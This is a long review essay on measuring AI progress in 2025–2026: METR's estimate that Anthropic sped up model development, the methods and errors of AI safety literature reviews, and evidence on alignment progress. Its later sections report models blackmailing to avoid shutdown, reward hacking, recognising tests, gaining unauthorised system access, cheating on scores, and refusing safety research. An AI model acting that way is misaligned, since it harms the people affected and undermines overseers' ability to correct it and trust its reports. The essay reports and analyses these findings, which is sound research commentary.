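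Most likely, progress in the year Leech reviewed was faster than in 2022 and 2023, but the speed-up began in 2024.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gave evidence of another speed-up, this time inside one company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the investigation took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

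METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It added that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out the important restriction to well-specified tasks, summarising the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

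The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. According to the web profile *Epoch AI*, Anthropic combined Epoch AI's public data with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and few models and tests appear in both datasets. The resulting scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's. METR's best estimate was that scores on Anthropic's version had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. A related page, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, says that by the spring most of the available benchmarks were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, which made its score less certain.

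METR's result depends partly on models that the public had not seen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at the public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. Adding the newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. This fits Leech's suspicion that the most capable models were hidden from the public, which is a problem for every reviewer who works from public releases.

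### A jump, a late arrival or a faster pace

A single large improvement can look like a faster pace for a while. Anthropic's earlier trend was about 13.6 points a year on its own index, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, equal to about five months of progress. A year containing that jump would show growth of about 19 points, or 1.4 times the old rate, even if everything else continued as before. Growth would return to 13.6 points the following year. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos Preview but was less capable, was only one point above the old trend, so the improvement did not extend to every new model.

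dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart to test this explanation. The internal models argue against a jump alone, but the data fit well with a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. On that account Anthropic did speed up, by somewhat less than METR's headline figure.

Another objection is that Anthropic may have sped up later than OpenAI. After METR's report appeared, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the industry's speed-up in 2024 was OpenAI's, because OpenAI's models made up most of the frontier at the time. Anthropic's models did not speed up in this way until late 2025, when their growth roughly doubled too. Each company would then have sped up once, and Anthropic's speed-up might have come from the same kind of reinforcement learning that had helped OpenAI a year earlier.

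METR's own figures give this objection some support. When its analysts included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR suggested that earlier figures understated Anthropic's models, or that these models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A late start at Anthropic would also help explain the gap, but it probably doesn't explain all of the acceleration, because the figure for all developers is still above 1.

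The cause matters because a one-time change in training methods would not reinforce itself, while AI that speeds up AI research might. METR's staff tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. On the simplest reading, if the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI's contribution alone would bring it to about 1.7 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and thought other factors had played a larger role in late 2025. In the spring, Anthropic had credited the upward bend to advances by its human researchers. So Leech may well have been right that AI was not accelerating research much in 2025, even if that had changed by October 2026.

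### What Anthropic redacted

Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The terms of the investigation allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information from the report, and allowed METR to disclose any removals and whether the findings depended on the missing information. METR published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and cautioned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

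The missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks, meaning anything that might stop the pace from increasing further. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data for the next 12 months, according to a summary by Globaia, but its view changed several times during the work. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal. Mowshowitz suggests that the published argument is only the part METR was allowed to make, and that the full case is stronger. That may be true, but readers cannot tell how much stronger. Mowshowitz also reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which counts in its favour.

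An earlier case shows that a company's omissions can change a reader's impression. In August, Anthropic publicly described the gain in research speed from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

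### Whether usefulness caught up

The other half of Leech's verdict, that AI had not become proportionally more useful, is harder to test. Revenue is one possible measure, since customers presumably pay for what helps them. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But the total can accelerate even when no company does. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased. For example, if a company with 90% of the revenue grows 3.5-fold a year and its rival grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second.

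People who use AI at work also report larger benefits. In a METR survey published in May 2026, respondents estimated that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. They gave both estimates at the same time, so the earlier figure depends on memory. Leech had already pointed to a METR experiment which found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down and that even skilled people are very bad at judging how much AI helps them. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the 2026 survey, and METR suspects this is because they had such findings in mind.

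## How a year of safety research is collected and sorted

Safety research has no common scale, whereas reviewers of capabilities can start from scores. A year of safety research consists of papers, blog posts and company documents on dozens of loosely related problems, so reviewers first have to find this work and decide which pieces belong together. Earlier reviewers sorted it by institution or by idea, while the Shallow Review sorts it by research agenda.

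### Larks's reviews for donors

From 2016 to 2021, a writer using the pseudonym Larks published a yearly *AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*. He wrote it for people deciding where to donate, and compared his role to a securities analyst's. The last edition covers work from 1 December 2020 to 30 November 2021. Each organisation has an entry with summaries of its papers and usually a note on its finances. Larks filed each paper under its first author's organisation and tagged it with a subject, such as "Interpretability" or "GameTheory", so that readers could also search by subject.

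He relied mainly on public information, asked a few questions by email, and concentrated on papers because they are easier to measure than outreach. In his first review, he also asked whether researchers with no special concern for safety would have produced a paper anyway. By 2021 he was giving less credit to safety work that also made AI systems more capable.

Larks could be blunt in his comments. He called a 2021 paper on learning by imitation excellent, but was confused by an essay in which the researcher Andrew Critch argued that competition could push AI-run companies into destroying humanity even if each AI was well aligned. Larks objected that companies in perfect competition could afford neither fortified compounds nor a war with their customers. He was less sure of himself on theory, and in the edition for 2017 he described one group's mathematical work on the nature of agents as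 hard to judge independently because its value depended so much on the group's long-term vision. He later noted that, because he wasn't an expert, he could evaluate wordy essays more easily than technical papers, though he thought the technical papers were worth much more.

For finances he used a simple ratio:

years of reserves = (cash + pledged funding) ÷ next year's planned budget

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university research groups, had about $2.4 million and planned to spend about $2.0 million in 2022, so it had enough for 1.2 years at that rate. Larks treated this figure as a rough sign of how urgently a charity needed money, and was sceptical of charities that wanted to hold much more than 18 months of spending in reserve.

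Because he was advising donors, his conclusions don't show which research he thought was best. In 2021 he wrote that many of the organisations doing the best work were poor places to donate, since they were companies, already had enough money or disclosed too little. He gave his own donation to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individual researchers, and wrote this choice in a simple cipher so that readers could make up their own minds first.

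Sorting by institution also distorted the coverage. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley published far more than Larks could discuss, so he picked the papers that interested him most. He pointed out that a small organisation with a single report would have had all its work covered, which made CHAI's output look smaller than it was. Still, *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review* praises him for drawing coherent conclusions about where the field was heading, and calls this much harder than summarising a year of papers.

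Larks stopped writing the review in August 2022. In *Larks's Quick takes* (2022), he explained that it took a lot of time, he had many conflicts of interest, and he no longer needed it to stay involved in the community. He also thought large funders had left small donors with fewer useful opportunities. If a large funder already supported an organisation, a small gift would mostly replace money the organisation was going to get anyway. If the large funders had decided against funding a big organisation, a small donor who disagreed was probably wrong. And Larks was unlikely to know of small organisations that the large funders had missed.

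Some readers had never used the review to choose a charity. One replied in *Larks's Shortform* that it was a good way to catch up on missed research, and that beginners could get an overview by picking a dozen papers from each edition. Another suggested that the review could now do more good by changing large funders' minds. In a later comment, Larks recalled "a huge amount of somewhat painful work" and said he had never been sure how many people it helped. Some donors told him they had benefited, occasionally years afterwards. The highlight was probably a mention by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, but Larks knew of nothing Suleyman had done as a result.

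### Shah's review of ideas

Rohin Shah was a doctoral student at CHAI, best known for the weekly Alignment Newsletter, according to the introduction to his talk *What's been happening in AI alignment?* His *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* covers public work from 2019 and some from 2018. It has a long version of about 8,300 words and a summary of about 1,600. He organised it by argument and topic, starting with the basic case for expecting danger from AI.

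By default, Shah explained each argument in a way its author would accept, without judging it, and he put his own opinions in italics. He thought of the material as a graph in which each post is a point and lines join closely related posts. A written review has to present posts in sequence, so he chose an order that kept the connections he found most striking, and warned in the preamble that this order did not reflect importance.

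This approach works only for subjects that the reviewer knows well. Shah barely covered interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because he had not been following it and did not think he could summarize it well. He left out most work on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model) for the same reason. The 2025 Shallow Review lists more than 200 works in its interpretability section. Interpretability did grow in those years, but comparing the two reviews makes the growth look much larger than it was.

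The overview *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* appeared between Larks's last edition and the first Shallow Review, and combined some features of both. Its table lists groups and projects with the problem each addressed, its approach and its size. Team Shard, for example, had four to six people working on how training gives a model its values.

### From raw links to research agendas

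Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers the year from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025, with a few exceptions. The team searched for "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in titles and abstracts on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, often before formal publication. They added all papers by about 120 safety researchers, every post on the Alignment Forum, and posts about AI on the related site LessWrong. They also used four writers' collections of links, several conference pages and a year of unsystematic reading on Twitter.

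After collecting about 300 links by hand, the team wrote software that used language models to extract details about each work, filter out irrelevant links and suggest which research agenda each remaining work belonged to. The automatic passes missed things in systematic ways, so people reclassified all the links that had survived a cautious first filter. This manual check would catch papers that a model had misclassified, but might not catch those it had wrongly filtered out.

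Team members divided the agendas among themselves and revised the categories as they worked. They asked ten friends in AI safety to review a draft of about 80 pages, then asked 50 technical researchers to quickly check the parts they knew best.

The team gives totals of about 700 works from more than 2,000 links, but also of about 800 works and more than 3,000 links. The numbers printed beside the entries add up to 826, including 54 works in a separate section on companies. Many works appear more than once, so the team may have counted each work once to get 700 and every listing to get 800.

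Excluding the companies, there are 772 listings in 74 entries, or about ten per entry. At two hours per entry, the team had about 12 minutes per work, even if they spent all of it reading. For the longest entry, with 57 works, they had about two minutes per work. That is enough time to learn what a paper is about, but not to check its results.

The team defines its basic unit, the research agenda, loosely. The works in an agenda may share an aim, a method, or only "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Anthropic's work on circuits, the small mechanisms inside a model, is a coherent programme with its own team. Iterative alignment, the routine adjustment of models by training them on feedback about their output, is at the other extreme. It has no leader, and the review team estimates that more than 500 people work on it "in some sense".

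The agendas form a tree, with broad headings that divide into narrower ones, but a work can appear on several branches. One OpenAI paper on emergent misalignment is listed under OpenAI, emergent misalignment, shaping a model's character, and comparing a model before and after extra training. This repetition helps readers who come to the paper from different directions, but they can't add up the entries to get the size of the field. The team also tried having AI build the categories from the papers, but found the results poor.

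### What an entry contains

The entry on chain-of-thought monitoring is typical. Researchers on this agenda read the reasoning a model writes before its answer and look for signs of deception or other misbehaviour. The entry's theory of change, or account of how success would make AI safer, is that overseers could notice a harmful plan before the model acts on it. This requires that the written reasoning accurately reflect what the model is doing, and that training not teach the model to disguise it. The team estimates that 10 to 100 people work on the agenda, and lists 17 works, some of the researchers, the main funders and four critiques.

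Another label names the problems the agenda could solve if it succeeded. They come from a list by the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, and include the possibility that a superintelligent system could fool its human supervisors. Many entries also have a "target case", from a scheme by Richard Ngo, which shows how hard the agenda's researchers expect alignment to be. In the optimistic case, for example, models' written reasoning is honest and deception is difficult for them. In the worst case, models commonly seek power and can deceive people without practice. "Pessimistic" means between the two. Several entries instead have the label "average", which the team doesn't define.

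All these labels are the team's best guesses. The review gives agendas no overall grade, so the published critiques it lists are the nearest thing to a judgement of them. The team found these critiques by searching for posts and papers that cite the work, and warns that its list is probably very incomplete. An agenda may also have no critiques listed because nobody has made the effort to criticise it in public.

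### What the review leaves out

The team defines AI safety as technical work intended to stop future AI systems from having large unintended harmful effects. This excludes work on misuse, because someone who uses a model to build a weapon intends the harm. The team also excludes policy, strategy, AI rights, general capability evaluations, and practical work such as standards and secure data centres.

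In practice, the limits on what the list includes are less strict. An entry called "Capability evals" has 34 works, including a benchmark for whether long answers stick to their source documents. Another entry has six works on whether models know things that would help someone make biological or chemical weapons, which is mainly a question of misuse. Readers therefore can't assume that the list covers these subjects fully or that it leaves them out.

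### Three editions compared

The first edition, from 2023, had about 200 links, the second about 300 and the third about 800. The team explains the latest jump by saying, "We looked harder and the field has grown." It also estimates that the field grows by about 20% a year. At that rate, 300 links in 2024 would have become 360 in 2025, so most of the increase probably came from the wider search. The three totals are therefore a poor measure of how fast safety research is growing.

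The editions also differ in what they record. In the first, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, Gavin Leech explained that he and his colleagues, unlike Larks, were not mainly trying to direct donations. They covered everything from huge companies to lone researchers, and suggested using funding and staff numbers as a rough measure of each agenda's size. By 2025, the team had stopped compiling public funding figures, though some entries still mention amounts.

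The 2025 edition has new sections on training data, on systems with many AIs and on the written rules that companies give their models. Evaluations grew so numerous that they now have their own main heading. The main division, which used to be between controlling models and understanding them, is now between black-box work, which deals mostly with a model's inputs and outputs, and white-box work, which looks inside the model. An agenda can therefore move or disappear between editions without any change in the research. The team says it will have to adapt the categories again in future years.

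Arb Research had apparently not published a 2026 edition by early December 2026. An edition on the same schedule would hardly be late, since the period it covered would have ended only on 30 November. The team expects that a list this detailed will eventually be too long to compile by hand, even with help from language models.

### What the counts can and cannot say

The staff estimates show why the number of works in an entry is a poor measure of effort or success.

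| Agenda | What researchers do | Works listed | Estimated staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Attack models to find their weaknesses | 57 | More than 100 |
| Sparse coding | Break a model's internal activity into recognisable features | 44 | 50–100 |
| Natural abstractions | Develop a theory of how minds form concepts | 10 | 1–10 |
| Safeguards | Build filters and monitors around a model in use | 6 | More than 100 |
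| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Use weaker models to supervise stronger ones | 4 | 2–20 |

Natural abstractions has at least one listed work per person, and safeguards has fewer than one for every 16 people. The most likely explanation is that theorists publish their ideas as they go, often in blog posts, while people who build safeguards mostly work inside companies and produce software. The number of listed works therefore depends more on how a group publishes than on how much work it does.

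Red-teaming has the longest list partly because its results come in small, separate pieces. A researcher who finds a new way to get past a model's refusals can write a paper about it, then try to do the same with the next model. The team lists two works twice, a paper on AI agents that blackmail or leak secrets in simulated companies and a testing tool called Petri, so the 57 entries cover at most 55 works. Another entry is a funder's list of the research it would like to support.

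A large count can also include work that criticizes an agenda, so it isn't necessarily a sign of success. The 44 works on sparse coding include arguments both for and against the method's usefulness. One paper shows that two runs of the method on the same data find different features, and the team lists it as both an output of the agenda and a critique. Another critique is Google DeepMind's announcement that it was giving such work lower priority after disappointing results.

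The count for weak-to-strong generalisation depends heavily on how papers are sorted. Four works are listed under it, and only two have the term in their titles. A fifth paper, which also has the term in its title, is in an entry on using AI to improve AI. A sixth, on whether strong models might deceive their weak supervisors, is listed only as a critique. Including both would raise the count from four to six, while adding two papers to the red-teaming list would barely change its size.

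The counts are more useful for large differences between broad areas. About 200 of the 772 listings are for white-box research and 183 are for evaluations, compared with 65 for theory. A few misplaced papers couldn't close that gap, so the counts are good evidence that researchers published much more on testing and inspecting models than on the mathematical foundations of alignment, at least in the places where the team looked. The counts don't measure whether this work reduced any risk.

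### Work that is hard to write up

The team tries to include early ideas that are difficult to explain, but admits that "in general we fail". It mostly finds work on problems that are already clear enough to write a paper about. It uses only public information, which excludes private documents and chat groups.

Counting published work affects some kinds of research more than others. A researcher with a new attack or benchmark can post a result within months, but one still trying to work out what the problem is may have nothing to show for years. At the bottom of the review, the team lists three organisations it knew were active but that published no technical safety work during the year, including Conjecture, which works on what it calls cognitive software. These organisations add nothing to the counts. Company research can also be hard to count even when it is public. Much of OpenAI's published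 safety work is in system cards, the roughly 60-page reports that come with new models and cover many different tests.

Larks had the same difficulty. He noted how much discussion took place in private documents he couldn't see, and worried about research that was kept secret because it might help others build dangerous systems. Funders who trust researchers to work in secret may be paying people who do nothing, but refusing to fund them gives them a reason to publish things that should stay secret. Larks found no good solution. The Shallow Review team reasonably warns readers not to treat the omission of a paper or a person as strong evidence against them, but newcomers who use the list to choose a field will still see mostly agendas with published work.

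### Invented titles

Soon after the 2025 edition came out, a reader from AE Studio, a company that looks for promising alignment ideas others have overlooked, reported serious errors in the entry on the company's work. The entry listed three works whose links led to real research but whose titles were invented, including "Learning Representations of Alignment". It also cited a critique that the reader couldn't find, with a placeholder link containing the words "example-critique". The reader thought a language model had made up the titles and the critique, and wondered how many other entries had the same problem.

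The team has since corrected the entry. It now lists the three real titles the reader supplied, and the space for critiques is empty.

When another reader asked how much AI had helped write the review, the team replied that it had written all the text itself and pointed to its notes on method. According to the notes, the team gave language models one simple task at a time, including extracting details and final formatting, and watched the results closely. Both statements could be true, because a model asked to extract a title can produce a false one without writing any of the review's prose. That would explain the false titles with correct links, but not the placeholder, which looks more like a leftover template example or an attempt to fill an empty field.

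The problem went beyond AE Studio. In the entry on synthetic data, which covers the use of AI-generated examples in alignment training, the team credits a paper on "inoculation prompting" to Said Boulite and colleagues, but elsewhere it credits the same paper to Nevan Wichers and colleagues. Another paper in the entry, on getting answers from models without human labels, is also credited elsewhere to a different lead author, Jiaxin Wen. The entry's list of researchers includes Wichers and Wen but none of the people named beside its eight papers, so something most likely went wrong with the authors for several papers at once. A separate error affects the entries on "pragmatic" and "other" interpretability, which have the same list of ten researchers and the same staff estimate of 30 to 60. The team probably split one entry into two and copied the details, and anyone who adds the estimates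 will count the same people twice.

The expert checks were poorly suited to catching such mistakes. A reviewer who glances at a familiar subject will notice that an important paper is missing but may not click on every link, and the invented titles sounded plausible. The person who noticed them worked at the company the papers were attributed to.

Larks also made mistakes, without using AI, and readers corrected them. In the 2021 edition, he attributed a CHAI intern's paper to another organisation, and one of his links led to the wrong paper. But the work he listed existed, and he named it correctly. The Shallow Review's mistakes could be fairly easy to fix. The team has published its code and its 3,300 candidate links, so a simple program could compare most of the printed titles and authors with the linked pages.

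## What counts as progress in safety

Reviewers use the word "progress" for several different things, so even a perfect list of the year's safety papers would not show whether AI had become safer. Research on blackmail by AI models illustrates four of them. In 2025, Anthropic published a case study of models acting as agents in fictional ethical dilemmas. The first kind of progress is the publication itself, which is what the Shallow Review counts. The second is the study's new finding that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The third came later, when researchers at Anthropic developed training methods that made this behaviour rarer in tests, and the fourth came when the company used those methods on the models it sells. A fifth kind would be a fall in the overall risk from AI, which also depends on how capable the year's models became and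 how widely people used them.

These claims need different evidence. A reader can confirm a publication by following a link, but someone has to repeat the experiment to confirm a finding, and test a method on situations its inventors did not train for to confirm that it works. Outsiders mostly have to take a company's word that it uses a method internally. Nobody can directly observe a fall in the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

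### Estimates of the overall change

Leech wanted to give a number for the overall change in safety in his essay on 2025. His description of it amounts to a sum:

change in risk = growth in dangerous capability and agent performance − alignment gained with capability − combined effect of safeguards in use

Leech calls the result the net change in safety, but as he sets it out, a positive result means more danger. The middle term accounts for improvements that make a model both more useful and safer. A model that follows instructions better, for instance, is less likely to cause an accident.

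He could not give the number, and his essay contains several reasons. Companies don't disclose all their safeguards, so outside researchers usually test methods one at a time. When an attack on a commercial model fails, they can't tell which safeguard stopped it. The combined effect also depends on whether different safeguards fail on the same cases. If two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests, together they miss 1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if they miss the same requests. The effort can also change within a year. OpenAI said that safety checks had used up to 16% of total computing power in some launches, and that it often begins with strict policies and adjusts them later. Even with full disclosure, the three terms would need a common unit.

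Leech's evidence on the newest reasoning models was mixed. They refused more malicious requests and flattered users less, but they acted more independently and did more reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing what the user wants. He tentatively concluded that models had become less likely to misbehave but could do more harm when they did, though he was less sure of this than before.

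Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment, was more willing to judge the overall trend. The graphs in his March 2026 post, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, are "fake" because they illustrate his intuitions. He sees capability growing exponentially and alignment improving with it on several measures, including how well models follow their developers' written rules. But he thinks alignment is improving too slowly for the rising stakes, and that models are still far from reliable enough for high-stakes uses.

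A made-up example shows how both halves of this view can be true. Suppose a model misbehaves seriously in 3 of every 1,000 tasks, and its successor in 1 of every 1,000. If people gave the first model a million tasks and the second ten million, the number of serious cases would rise from 3,000 to 10,000. The harm could grow even faster if the newer model had access to more important systems.

Barak thought the best news was that alignment kept improving even after models had outgrown reliable human supervision. He credited this partly to models not scheming or colluding much, which lets developers use some models to monitor others. He warned that if models did start to scheme, developers would find it hard even to measure their alignment. The worst news, in his view, was that he saw no sign of governments and institutions getting ready. Barak's view of the overall direction is plausible and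 fits Leech's evidence, but neither measured the gap between alignment and the stakes.

### Emergent misalignment as good news

Leech's choice for the great safety discovery of 2025 was that bad behaviours are correlated in current models. He drew this lesson from emergent misalignment, in which a few thousand steps of narrow training affect a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects.

Emergent misalignment is a failure of existing methods. Developers had put a lot of work into making these models behave well, and a little further training undid much of it. This is also a security problem, since many customers can train models further on their own data.

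Yet Leech thought the discovery was good news on balance. If a model's bad behaviours are linked, its good ones may be too, and developers might improve many of them by training on a few. He had one possible example, in which training a model to be honest about silly errors also made it more honest about hidden objectives. So the discovery was clear progress in understanding models, but as of 2025 it had only raised the possibility of a better training method.

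### Training models not to blackmail

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) provided better evidence for this hope. In one of its test scenarios, Claude handles email for a fictional organisation and learns that the employee who is about to wipe it is having an affair. The researchers measured how often Claude threatened to reveal the affair.

The obvious first approach, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, only reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A larger set of such examples, about 85 million tokens (pieces of words), reduced it to about 1%.

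Training on three million tokens of advice gave the same improvement as the 85 million tokens. In the advice examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, so the AI never faces the dilemma itself. As with emergent misalignment, training in one kind of situation changed behaviour in another, but this time the change was for the better.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, the text in which Anthropic describes the values it wants Claude to have. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not written to target blackmail. These figures cover only blackmail, so they aren't comparable with the 22% average. A 19% blackmail rate is still far from safe, but the experiment used only part of Anthropic's training. Claude Opus 4.5, which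 had the full set of improvements, scored 0% on the company's tests for this kind of misbehaviour.

A score near zero can also be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but Anthropic had trained it on artificial scenarios much like them. In situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it can remove the visible misbehavior while leaving most of the underlying problem. It would therefore be a mistake for a reviewer to list Sonnet 4.5's blackmail score as a safety milestone, even though the score is accurate.

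Anthropic has used the new methods on every production model since Opus 4.5. This is practical progress, but it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from these methods because the company changed other training data and rewards in the same period. The effect on catastrophic risk was probably small. The researchers judged that models were not yet capable enough for a tendency to blackmail to be catastrophic.

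*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, provides some outside evidence from a government test. It checked whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. The test found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in the research. Refusing is not sabotage, but developers who hope to use these models for safety work would still count it as a failure. It also leaves fewer chances to observe sabotage.

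### Models that recognise a test

All these results rely on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, makes this assumption doubtful. Leech reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected tests 58% of the time, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had to overhaul its methods in response.

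Anthropic tested how much Sonnet 4.5's good results depended on the model recognising that it was being tested. It found patterns in the model's internal activity associated with this recognition and suppressed them. The rate of misbehaviour in artificial temptation scenarios rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%, so the original figure was probably too low. But the altered model still did less harm than Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, which suggests that much of the improvement is real. The figures are rough, since suppressing these patterns may have affected the model in other ways.

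Evaluation awareness is a finding in its own right, and it also weakens earlier evidence of progress. A reviewer who learns of it should trust good scores less if they come from tests the model could have recognised, including scores reported earlier in the same review.

Companies now include this caution in their own documents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, attempts the kind of overall judgement that Leech couldn't make. It argues through a series of claims, such as that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and states its conclusions in words such as "low" and "unlikely" instead of giving a total. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, OpenAI expanded its section on alignment to say that the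 absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Events that summer supported this caution. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after a configuration error gave them internet access. In a fourth, at the UK AI Security Institute, testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, so the incidents don't show what ordinary customers would have experienced. But besides poor security, Anthropic blamed two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Mythos 5 came out after Opus 4.5 and presumably had the improved training, which evidently did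 not prevent this behaviour.

### Safety research by AI

If AI could do alignment research, safety might keep pace with capability. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this idea on ten problems, including deception, invented facts and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. The agents shared their results and worked for up to 48 hours, with about 30 minutes of training for each method.

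On each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

Each problem's score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on its three to five benchmarks, calculated by multiplying the n shares together and taking the nth root. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 40%, but a geometric mean of zero. An agent therefore couldn't get a good score by fixing only one version of the problem.

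The best methods reduced all ten problems, did better than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But in runs on sycophancy that tested which parts of the system mattered, the complete system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap, so it reduced the problem without solving it.

The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven problems for which people had submitted ideas. But the researchers had up to eight hours to write a proposal and could not test or revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average by chance. Chen and colleagues accept that this was not a direct comparison. They conclude that agents can search through far more methods than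 people can, and that people can then refine the promising ones.

A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of the cheating was resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. The researchers warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that other agents might.

In an early test closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65% on an alignment test, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on that test, which covers only the ten problems, so the result can't show that the best version was nearly as well aligned as the released one in general.

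These methods depend on a benchmark that shows whether a change helped. Many questions in safety research have none, so researchers must judge which projects are worth trying. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models match this judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them, discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used only the 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal that the researchers preferred 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing.

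With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so even Fable 5 may have been little better than chance. It did worse when both proposals answered the same question. It got 69% right on the 74 pairs in which the questions differed, which, combined with its overall score, implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right, fewer than expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing two answers to the same question pay too much attention to how directly each one answers it. That would be easier to fix than a general lack of judgement. The benchmark also treats the researchers' preferences as correct, although nobody carried out the projects to see which ones succeeded.

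*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a related weakness in AI research outside safety. AI agents read the literature up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which researchers compared with the papers people published in 2026. The agents were fairly good at finding the directions people later pursued, but worse at turning them into specific approaches.

For now, AI can speed up safety research that has clear scores. This fits Barak's view that AI will help with alignment but won't be a "magic bullet". Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability. Some failures appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers would need many long runs to study them.

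### Interpretability changes direction

A research team's change of plan is harder to classify. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey announced on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its main long-term aim, which was to fully understand how neural networks work. Over the previous year, the team had turned to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had reported a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Lewis Smith and seven colleagues.

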